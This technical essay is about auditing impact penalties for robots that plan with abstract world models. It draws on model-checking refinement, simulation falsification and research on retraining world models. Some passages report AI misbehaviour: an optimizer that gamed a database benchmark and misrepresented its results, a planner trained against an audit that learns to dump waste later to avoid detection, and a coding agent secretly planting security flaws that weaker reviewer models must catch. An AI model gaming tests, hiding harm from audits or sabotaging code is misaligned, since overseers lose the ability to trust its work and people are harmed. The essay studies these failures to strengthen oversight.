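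Next, someone has to judge whether the loss matters. A detailed reference model will contain many permanent changes that nobody minds, such as wear on the robot's tyres, and a search for the largest loss may return those first. The designer can give such losses a weight of zero and search again.

If the loss does matter, the designer revises the abstraction. For the box in the corner, the designer only has to split the cell "at the wall", because the model already records the box's position, but too coarsely. For the well, the designer has to add a variable. The designer then repeats the whole process, because new penalties may lead the planner to different plans.

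### Auditing the tank

The table shows four plans for the waste tank with $\gamma_r = 1$.

| Plan | Penalty with the well, $d$ | Penalty without the well, $d_\phi$ | Gap | Hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 3/8 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Dump | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Dump, refill, truck | 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The audit returns the dump under all three objectives. With a threshold of, say, 0.1, the only plans left are the dump and doing nothing, and the dump has the larger loss. It also has the largest gap and the largest hidden loss.

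The last plan in the table does the most damage, because it fouls the well and uses up the container. Its gap is only $1/8$, since the four-state model overestimates the container's loss by $1/8$, which offsets half of the hidden loss. With more variables, an overestimate could cancel a hidden loss completely.

Once the designer adds the well, the model used for the penalty is the same as the reference model. Both plans again have a penalty of $3/8$, and the robot goes back to using the truck. A second round against the same reference model finds no gap.

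If nobody can measure the water in the well, the designer could record whether the robot has ever dumped waste. In this example, only dumping fouls the well, and it does so permanently, so the record always matches the state of the well.

### False alarms and missed harms

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long used a similar loop to improve their abstractions. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a method for checking properties that must hold on every path. The method uses may-transitions, so a property that holds in the abstract model also holds in the concrete system, but a violation in the abstract model may not be real. When the model checker finds a violation, it returns the path that causes it, called a *counterexample*, and engineers can test whether the path is real by replaying it in the concrete system.

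The replay tracks a set of concrete states. It starts with every possible starting state in the path's first cell, then takes their successors in the second cell, and so on. If the set becomes empty, no real run follows the path, and the alarm was false.

In one example, the system has 12 states in four cells of three, and the abstract path goes through all four cells. Replaying that path on the concrete states reaches {1, 2, 3}, then {4, 5, 6}, then {9}, and then no states. State 9 is a dead end. State 7 is in the same cell and leads to the fourth cell, but no real run reaches it. The false path exists only because the model merges states 7 and 9, so the method splits the cell to separate them.

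State 8, the cell's remaining member, is neither reachable nor connected to the fourth cell, so it could go in either half. When there are many such states, finding the split with the fewest new cells is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Clarke and colleagues simply group them with states like state 7. *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009) shows that how they are grouped can decide whether the model needs further refinement.

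The loop always ends, because every cell must keep at least one state. Clarke and colleagues used it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit memory elements, which two other model checkers had failed to verify. The loop took three refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

The audit runs through similar steps but looks for the opposite error.

| | Counterexample-guided refinement | Audit of an impact penalty |
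|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A path that violates the property in the abstract model | A plan with a low abstract penalty |
| Check | Does the path exist in the system? | Does the plan do lasting damage in the reference model? |
| Error it corrects | A false alarm | A missed harm |
| Revision | Split a cell | Split a cell or add a variable |
| End | The property holds in the abstract model, or a counterexample is real | The search finds no large loss that matters |

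An impact penalty can't reliably show that a plan is safe, but the replay is still useful if the designer applies it to the return path instead of the plan. For the box in the corner, the return path goes from "at the wall" to "open". The replay starts with the stuck box and finds no successor in "open", so the path is false. The retrievable position by the wall corresponds to state 7, and putting it and the corner in separate abstract states removes the false path.

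This replay reveals no error in the tank example, because the robot can get back to "full, new" by refilling. The designer has to require that the path end in the baseline *state*, which includes a clean well, rather than anywhere in the baseline cell. No path from the fouled well meets this requirement.

Splitting one cell at a time is also slow here. If the designer splits "full, new" by the condition of the well, the dump's penalty stays at 0, because the model now has a false path from "empty, new" to the clean half. Splitting "empty, new" as well gives six cells and penalties of $1/6$ for the dump and $1/2$ for the truck, and the robot still dumps at every weight above 3. The two penalties become equal only after the designer also splits the two cells with a used container.

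An earlier method by Robert Kurshan, which Clarke and colleagues cite as a forerunner, removes a false counterexample by adding whole variables, so it would add the well in one step. But it chooses variables by how they depend on one another, starting from those in the property. It would reach the well only if someone had already stated a property that depends on the well.

Random transitions make refinement harder. According to *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), removing one false counterexample may then require splitting several cells at once. Impact penalties usually assume a Markov decision process, so an audit that splits cells would have the same problem whenever actions have uncertain results.

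Refinement also suggests a way to build the abstraction. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains that a verifier can start with no predicates (yes-or-no statements about the state) and add them until it can prove the property. A designer could likewise start with a very coarse model of the tank and add only the variables that the audit shows to be necessary.

### Searching for failures in simulation

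Engineers also search for failures when they test cars, aircraft and ships in simulation. Corso and colleagues define *falsification* as finding a disturbance, such as another driver's sudden move, that makes a system violate a stated safety property. Random trials are unlikely to find rare failures, so the search usually uses a cost function that measures how close each run came to failing. For collisions, this might be the smallest distance between two vehicles. For properties written in temporal logic, it is often the *robustness*, which is negative if the run violates the property and otherwise measures how far the run was from a violation.

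The audit fits this scheme. Its property is that every plan either has an abstract penalty above $\tau$ or causes a concrete loss below some limit $L$. The robustness is

$$\rho(\pi) = \max\big(d_\phi(\pi) - \tau,\; L - d(\pi)\big),$$

and the search looks for a plan that makes it negative. With $\tau = L = 0.1$, the value is 0.4 for the truck, 0.1 for doing nothing and −0.1 for the dump.

According to Corso and colleagues, variables with large numerical values can dominate the robustness, much as differences in the number of states distort the raw gap. Rescaling the variables helps only if their ranges are known. Corso and colleagues also describe a method that measures each variable separately and learns which one to work on next. An audit could similarly search for losses to the well, the soil and the air one at a time, so that a large but trivial loss doesn't hide a small but serious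 one.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an agent to steer several ships into a ship that has a collision-avoidance system. The agent cannot see inside the simulated components, so it uses a memory of earlier observations. Its reward discourages abrupt turns, because engineers would learn little from a collision that only an absurd manoeuvre could cause. The trained agent could also be adapted to work against another version of the collision-avoidance system. This reuse would suit an audit, where the abstraction changes after every round.

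Unlike these falsification tests, which vary what happens around a fixed system, an audit varies the robot's own plan. The harm it looks for is also harder to detect. A collision is easy to recognize in a simulator, but damage to the well shows up only if someone has put the well in the reference model.

### Learning from the planner's own mistakes

No one appears to have published the results of running this audit on an impact penalty. The closest working examples are two projects from 2026 that let a planner optimize freely against its world model and then retrained the model on the results.

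Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner entirely inside a fixed world model that predicts compressed camera images. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up a cube and move it to a goal. In the failures, they found that one of their two world models, LeWorldModel, predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed. They say better search cannot fix such an error.

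They therefore ran the trained planner in the simulator and recorded 3,600 episodes. They mixed these equally with the original expert data, retrained the world model and then retrained the planner. They did this twice for each world model and kept the round that did better in validation (the first for LeWorldModel, the second for PLDM). The table gives success rates when the goal is 25 steps away. Doing nothing already counts as a success 56 percent of the time, so the rescaled score, which uses the same runs, sets that rate to zero.

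| World model | Success before | Success after | Rescaled score before | Rescaled score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

False grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel. Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and that it is still an open question when the problem comes back.

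Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did something similar for a simulated car, and they also prove why a planner's own choices are the place to look for errors. Let $J(a)$ be the score that the model predicts for a plan $a$, $J^*(a)$ its true score, and $e(a) = J(a) - J^*(a)$ the model's error. If $\hat a$ is the plan that the planner chooses and $a^*$ is the best plan, then

$$J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \;\le\; e(\hat a) - e(a^*).$$

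This follows from $J(\hat a) \ge J(a^*)$, since the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score. The loss from using a wrong model therefore depends on its errors for two plans, the best one and the chosen one. In the tank example at $\beta = 4$, if the score that includes the well is the true one, the four-state model overrates the dump by 1.5 and underrates the truck by 0.5. The formula limits the loss to 2 points, and the actual loss is 1. Errors on other plans do no harm, so an audit can concentrate on plans that a planner would pick.

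Qu and colleagues first trained their model on 22 million steps of simulated driving, much of it deliberately bad. Their planner then drove for about 28 simulated hours while they kept updating the model on a mixture of the original data and the planner's recent driving. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, rose from 0.70 to 0.77. When they updated only the model's predictions of how the scene would change, and not its predictions of reward and collision risk, the score rose by 0.02, which was not statistically significant.

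The score did not improve in two towns where the planner had never driven during the updates. Retraining corrects the model where the planner has been, so this kind of audit would have to cover the places where people intend to use the robot.

Their results also show why testing a model on recorded data isn't enough. In a test on recorded collisions, the system's component for predicting collision risk gave a probability above one half in 95 to 97 percent of cases from one second before impact onward. The final system had 68 collisions of its own while moving. In the last 1.6 seconds before impact, the updated component reached that level for only 4 percent of the collisions with vehicles and 5 percent of those with pedestrians. It had no false alarms in either test. Selection probably explains much of the difference. The planner avoids plans with a high predicted risk, so the collisions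 that remain are mostly ones the component fails to predict.

Both projects correct prediction errors, but neither adds variables that the model omits. Sommer and Schilling penalize changes to the way the model compresses images, and Qu and colleagues leave that part of their model fixed. The retrained models therefore make better predictions about largely the same features. The car's view of the road includes lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, but no puddles, so no amount of further driving would teach it to avoid splashing people. A missed grasp or a collision shows up in the training data, but the hidden effect of a dump does not, so retraining the four-state model of the tank on a thousand dumps would change nothing.

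## What an audit can and cannot establish

An audit that finds a plan with a hidden effect, such as the dump, proves that the abstraction is wrong, but only relative to the reference model. If the plant had sealed the ground under the drain and the reference model did not include the seal, the error would be in the reference model.

An audit can prove that an optimizer has hidden irreversible effects, but not that it has hidden none. *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes the same point about AI evaluations and problems in general.

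### Random trials and chosen plans

Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 has a hidden effect and the designer tests 300 plans at random. The chance that none of the 300 has a hidden effect is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74 percent. With 95 percent confidence, 300 clean trials rule out only rates above about 1 in 100. If a planner chooses among 10,000 plans, about ten of them will have hidden effects, and the chance that none do is about 1 in 20,000.

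The planner won't necessarily choose one of the ten plans with hidden effects. If hidden effects were unrelated to the score, the highest-scoring of the 10,000 plans would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of those ten. But the ten avoid a penalty that other plans incur, so a heavy enough penalty can make them the ten highest-scoring plans.

Random testing could in principle make up for this with enough trials. If a planner considers 10,000 plans, the rate of hidden effects must be below about 1 in 195,000 to give a 95 percent chance that none of those plans has one. Establishing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence takes about 584,000 trials with no hidden effect, 58 times the number of plans the planner considers. A directed search for harmful plans with low penalties needs far fewer trials, but it must search at least as hard as the planner does. Otherwise the planner may reach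 plans that the audit never tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a gridworld in which about 0.15 percent of layouts contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of these, while a deployment on 1,920 layouts will include about three. They studied a method from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which scores how close a system comes to failure in each test and extrapolates from the highest scores. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tested. Hidden effects may produce no near misses to extrapolate from, as with a robot that uses the truck a thousand times and never comes close to fouling the well.

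### How a weak search flatters an abstraction

A search may find nothing because there is nothing to find or because the search is poor. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in robots that plan using latent world models. Researchers rank these models by how often a robot reaches its goal, but the planner causes some of the failures. The paper calls a failure a *search error* if another planner with the same model, cost function and computing budget would avoid it, and a *model error* otherwise.

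Nobody can try every planner, but one good alternative gives a bound. Let $F(M, P)$ be the failure rate of planner $P$ with model $M$. If $P_0$ is the planner released with the model and $P_1$ is any other planner that uses only the model and the same budget, then

$$E_{\text{model}} \le F(M, P_1) \quad \text{and} \quad E_{\text{search}} \ge F(M, P_0) - F(M, P_1).$$

Each prediction step in the models takes a block of five actions. The released planner varies the five independently, so the variations largely cancel out and the robot's overall movement during a block changes little from one trial plan to the next. Yin and colleagues' alternative planner picks one action per block and repeats it five times. They ran both planners with three models on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped object into position, and on two navigation tasks.

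| Tasks | Episodes | Failures, released planner | Failures, new planner | Share due to search, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
| Navigation | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

Search caused at least 38 percent of the original failures, with 95 percent confidence. On one navigation task, the new planner removed 11 of a model's 13 failures, while replacing the model's predictor with a newer one removed 2.

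In an audit, a weak search makes a bad abstraction look good, because the harmful plans it misses aren't counted against the abstraction. Weak search had the opposite effect in these experiments, where it made good models look bad. The most harmful plan found so far gives only a lower bound on the worst hidden loss, which a better search could raise. A second, stronger search is therefore a useful test of the first, but if neither finds a harmful plan, a third search could still find one.

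The planner that performs best on the task may also be the wrong one for an audit. Yin and colleagues tried the repeated actions on 24 Push-T tasks with two planners, one that carries out the single plan the model rates highest and one that averages the best few. The single-plan planner succeeded 6 times. Of its five-step movements, 35.4 percent went outside the range of the training data, and the median cost of the states it reached was four times what the model had predicted. The averaging planner succeeded 21 times and left the range in 0.7 percent of cases. Yin and colleagues count failures from leaving the training range as search errors, since another planner can avoid them. But an auditor is looking for plans that the model rates too highly. An audit that used only the averaging planner could miss them, and someone might later deploy the single-plan planner.

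### When finding nothing is a proof

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in computer security. "This program has an exploit" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, which one example and a finite check can prove. "This program has no exploit" is a $\Pi_1$ statement about every possible attack, so no finite list of failed attacks proves it. The same asymmetry holds between "some plan has a hidden effect" and "no plan has a hidden effect" if the number of possible plans is unlimited.

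If a procedure proposes candidate examples, checks each one and gives up after a set number, its positive answers are always right. But if no algorithm can settle the question in general, the procedure's negative answers are wrong in infinitely many cases, however good the proposals are. A more capable AI model would find more examples within the budget, but only by changing the order in which candidates are checked. A negative answer is reliable if the designer knows a limit within which any example must turn up.

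The tank has such a limit. If the baseline is the starting state and the penalty depends only on the state in which a plan ends, the designer can check states instead of plans. The robot can reach seven states from the start. The two with a new container and a fouled well have an abstract penalty of 0 and a concrete penalty of $3/8$, so the audit finds them. If the designer adds the well and repeats the check, the result covers plans of every length, and no stronger planner can overturn it within that model. With 300 yes-or-no features, no computer could list all the states, so the designer would need a proof that covers many at once. *Provably safe systems* suggests that an AI could find such proofs, and people would need to trust only a verifier of perhaps a few hundred lines.

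A proof can also be correct but uninformative. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on what an agent can do through a fixed set of actions, warns that its checks would not catch a safety condition that holds only because nothing ever tests it. Suppose an audit of the tank covers only single actions, with $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.05. This excludes both the dump and the truck, so doing nothing is the only plan left. No plan below the threshold then does any damage, but the auditor learns nothing useful about the abstraction from this. An auditor should therefore report how many plans fell below the threshold.

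### What the reference model leaves out

Even a complete search covers only the reference model. Suppose the truck takes its containers to a landfill that leaks into a stream. Once the designer has added the well, the robot prefers the truck, and its plan passes the audit because neither the penalty's model nor the reference model includes the stream.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps in the verification of software written by AI agents. An *evaluation gap* exists if the tests accept a program that breaks its requirements in a situation covered by the model of its environment. A sound proof closes this gap. The *model gap* is the difference between that model and the real environment, and no reasoning within the model can show that it is closed. Adding detail only moves the model's boundary. The paper makes an exception for strictly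 bounded problems. For example, an engineer can prove that a circuit adds every pair of 8-bit numbers correctly, but the proof doesn't cover how hot the circuit gets.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which defined guaranteed safe AI, calls for a world model that includes every future effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, overestimates what could happen. The designer of a cautious reference model of the tank might assume that anything poured on the ground fouls all nearby water. They would then not need to know where the well is, but would still have to think to include water.

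More information has to come from outside the model. A second team could build its own reference model. Suppose each team has a 20 percent chance of leaving out the well. If their omissions are independent, both teams leave it out 4 percent of the time. But if half of each team's risk comes from the chance that a site plan they both use is faulty, the joint chance is about 11 percent, and adding more teams that use the same plan could not bring it below 10 percent. Krentsel and colleagues point out that extra AI reviewers who work from the same documents have the same blind spots. Yu likewise warns that a defence can fail if it shares assumptions or sources of information with the system it protects.

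Extra sensors can detect effects that nobody predicted, but only in the quantities they measure and only after the effects have begun. Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's assumptions while the system runs. They add that monitors built from the same documents as the model may repeat its omissions, so some measurements should come from an independent source.

Physical trials avoid the model altogether, but conditions are often too numerous, slow, expensive or risky to test. A trial of an irreversible act may itself do the damage. If the plant manager drains the tank to see whether the waste reaches the well, and it does, the well is fouled. Draining a spare tank at another site may give a different result because the ground is different. Pouring harmless dye down the drain would be safer, but it is informative only if dye and waste travel through the soil in the same way.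 Software companies often release a change to a few users first, which limits harm that grows with the number of users. Starting with a single tank would not help here, because one tank of waste is enough to foul the well.

A hydrologist would probably ask about wells straight away. But experts can review only a few plans, and the missing variable may lie outside their field. Krentsel and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the general rule behind their judgement. Showing experts the plans the planner prefers may therefore work better than giving them a list of variables.

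### Training against the audit

A designer can respond to an audit by revising the abstraction or by training the planner to avoid the plans that the audit catches. If the abstraction left out a well, adding it makes the penalty cover damage to the well. Training the planner may only teach it to avoid detection, because the audit becomes another proxy subject to Goodhart's law. Suppose each audit run ends at step 100 with a test of the tap water, and pollution takes 50 steps to reach the taps. The audit detects dumping at step 20 but not at step 60, so the robot learns to dump later.

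Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimizer whose task was to speed up a database. The benchmark generated its values from a starting number, so the optimizer stored only that number and recalculated each value on request. It reported about six times the original throughput and passed every correctness test, but the database no longer stored what users gave it.

Schwarzer and Niekum saw something similar when they trained language models so that the models' worst failures could be forecast more accurately. The models had to keep a password secret. When they were trained without safeguards, the squared forecast error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method blocks any training signal that would worsen a prompt's risk score.

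The risk score covers only the first token of each reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. A separate check therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. An untrained model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, including 170 where the leak came after the first token. The trained models leaked it in none of theirs. This check is good evidence because it was not used in training.

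Passing an audit can become weaker evidence when a designer reuses the audit to choose among abstractions, even if nobody trains the planner on it. Suppose an audit passes a faulty abstraction 10 percent of the time, and a designer tries up to 20 faulty abstractions, stopping when one passes. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. A held-out audit, which nobody used during development, would reject that abstraction 90 percent of the time if it had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first audit's.

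New starting states and search methods make the two audits' errors more independent. But if both audits use the same reference model, an abstraction that omits the stream passes both. A new reference model can reveal the omission, but it takes more work to build and is no longer an independent check once the designer has revised the abstraction in response. A sensible compromise is to test new plans after every revision and save a separately built reference model for the final check.

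### Who reports a hidden violation?

A designer may accept that some violations will happen and try to limit how often. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does this by adjusting the penalty weight after every action. Its penalty adds up how much each of several overseers' ratings of an action differs from the same overseer's rating of a safe default action. The weight then changes according to

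$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the observed loss, from 0 for a safe action to 1 for a full violation, $\alpha$ is the average loss that the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size. A violation raises the weight, and each safe action lowers it slightly.

Adding up the changes over $T$ actions shows that the average loss equals $\alpha + (\beta_T - \beta_0)/(\eta T)$. If the agent always takes the safe default once the weight reaches some level $\bar\beta$, the weight can't rise more than one step above that level. If it also starts no higher than that,

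$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\beta - \beta_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

The last term shrinks to zero over time, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The paper tests this on 300 real software issues. A coding agent wrote three patches for each issue, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch, and each saw only four other files from the project.

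| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The experimenters knew where they had planted the flaws, so the rule that adjusted the weight could take into account flaws that were hidden from the reviewers. In a second test, on text-based games, a language model labelled the ethical violations, so the method controlled the rate of violations that the model detected.

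Outside an experiment, someone has to notice the violation. If only a share $\rho$ of violations is reported, the rule keeps the reported rate near $\alpha$, but the true rate can be as high as $\alpha/\rho$. With a target of 5 percent and one violation in ten reported, half of all actions could be violations. If nobody tests the well, the guarantee places no limit on how often the robot fouls it. Late reports weaken the guarantee less than missing ones do. A delay of up to $D$ steps adds only $D/T$ to the bound, although the robot may do more damage before the report arrives.

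The guarantee also requires every action except the default to have a penalty above zero. In the undiscounted four-state model, dumping has no penalty, so reports of fouled wells only keep the robot dumping. Suppose the robot empties a series of tanks, each with its own well, starting from a weight of 4 with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$. If nobody reports anything, the weight falls by 0.015 per tank and drops below 2 after 134 tanks, at which point the robot goes back to using the truck.

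With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, dumping carries a small penalty and the robot stops once the weight reaches about 133. The guarantee then holds, but each report raises the weight by only 0.285, so the robot fouls about 450 wells before it first stops. The paper acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. Controlling an average is also an odd way to limit permanent damage, since later clean tanks lower the rate without restoring any wells.

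### What a certificate should state

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a short, checkable proof to an AI agent's important actions. It notes that such a proof shows the action meets a formal condition, but not that the condition captures what safety requires. A certificate for an impact penalty should therefore state which losses the penalty can represent.

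NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, is a useful template. It points out that every abstraction rests on the assumption that its simplifications won't significantly affect the model's intended uses. Engineers must record each abstraction with its reasons and consequences, along with the range of inputs over which the model agrees with the evidence. If someone uses the model outside its limits, the results must carry a warning stating which limit was exceeded, by how much and with what consequences. NASA also recommends listing significant effects that the uncertainty analysis did not consider.

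Yu adds that a safety claim should give the time horizon, the version and the threat conditions of the test. Krentsel and colleagues want each claim to have an owner and a list of events that would invalidate it. A certificate can also cover only part of a system. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies only the transitions on which an agent performs well. On the rest, poor performance could come from bad planning or a wrong model.

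For the revised tank model, a certificate might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variables in the model | Tank level, container, well |
| Known omissions | Soil and air at the plant (not measured), everything at the landfill (outside the plant) |
| Penalty | Undiscounted relative reachability, starting-state baseline, weight up to 26 |
| Reference model | The same eight states, so the audit cannot reveal a missing variable |
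| Search | All seven reachable states, which covers plans of any length |
| Result | No hidden loss within the reference model |
| Outside evidence | Monthly tests of the well and the town's tap water |
| Responsible person | Plant manager |
| Invalid if | The robot gains a new action, the plant changes its drains or landfill, or a water test fails |

If the search had covered only some of the states, the certificate would also have to name the search method and its computing budget, and it would lapse when someone installed a stronger planner.
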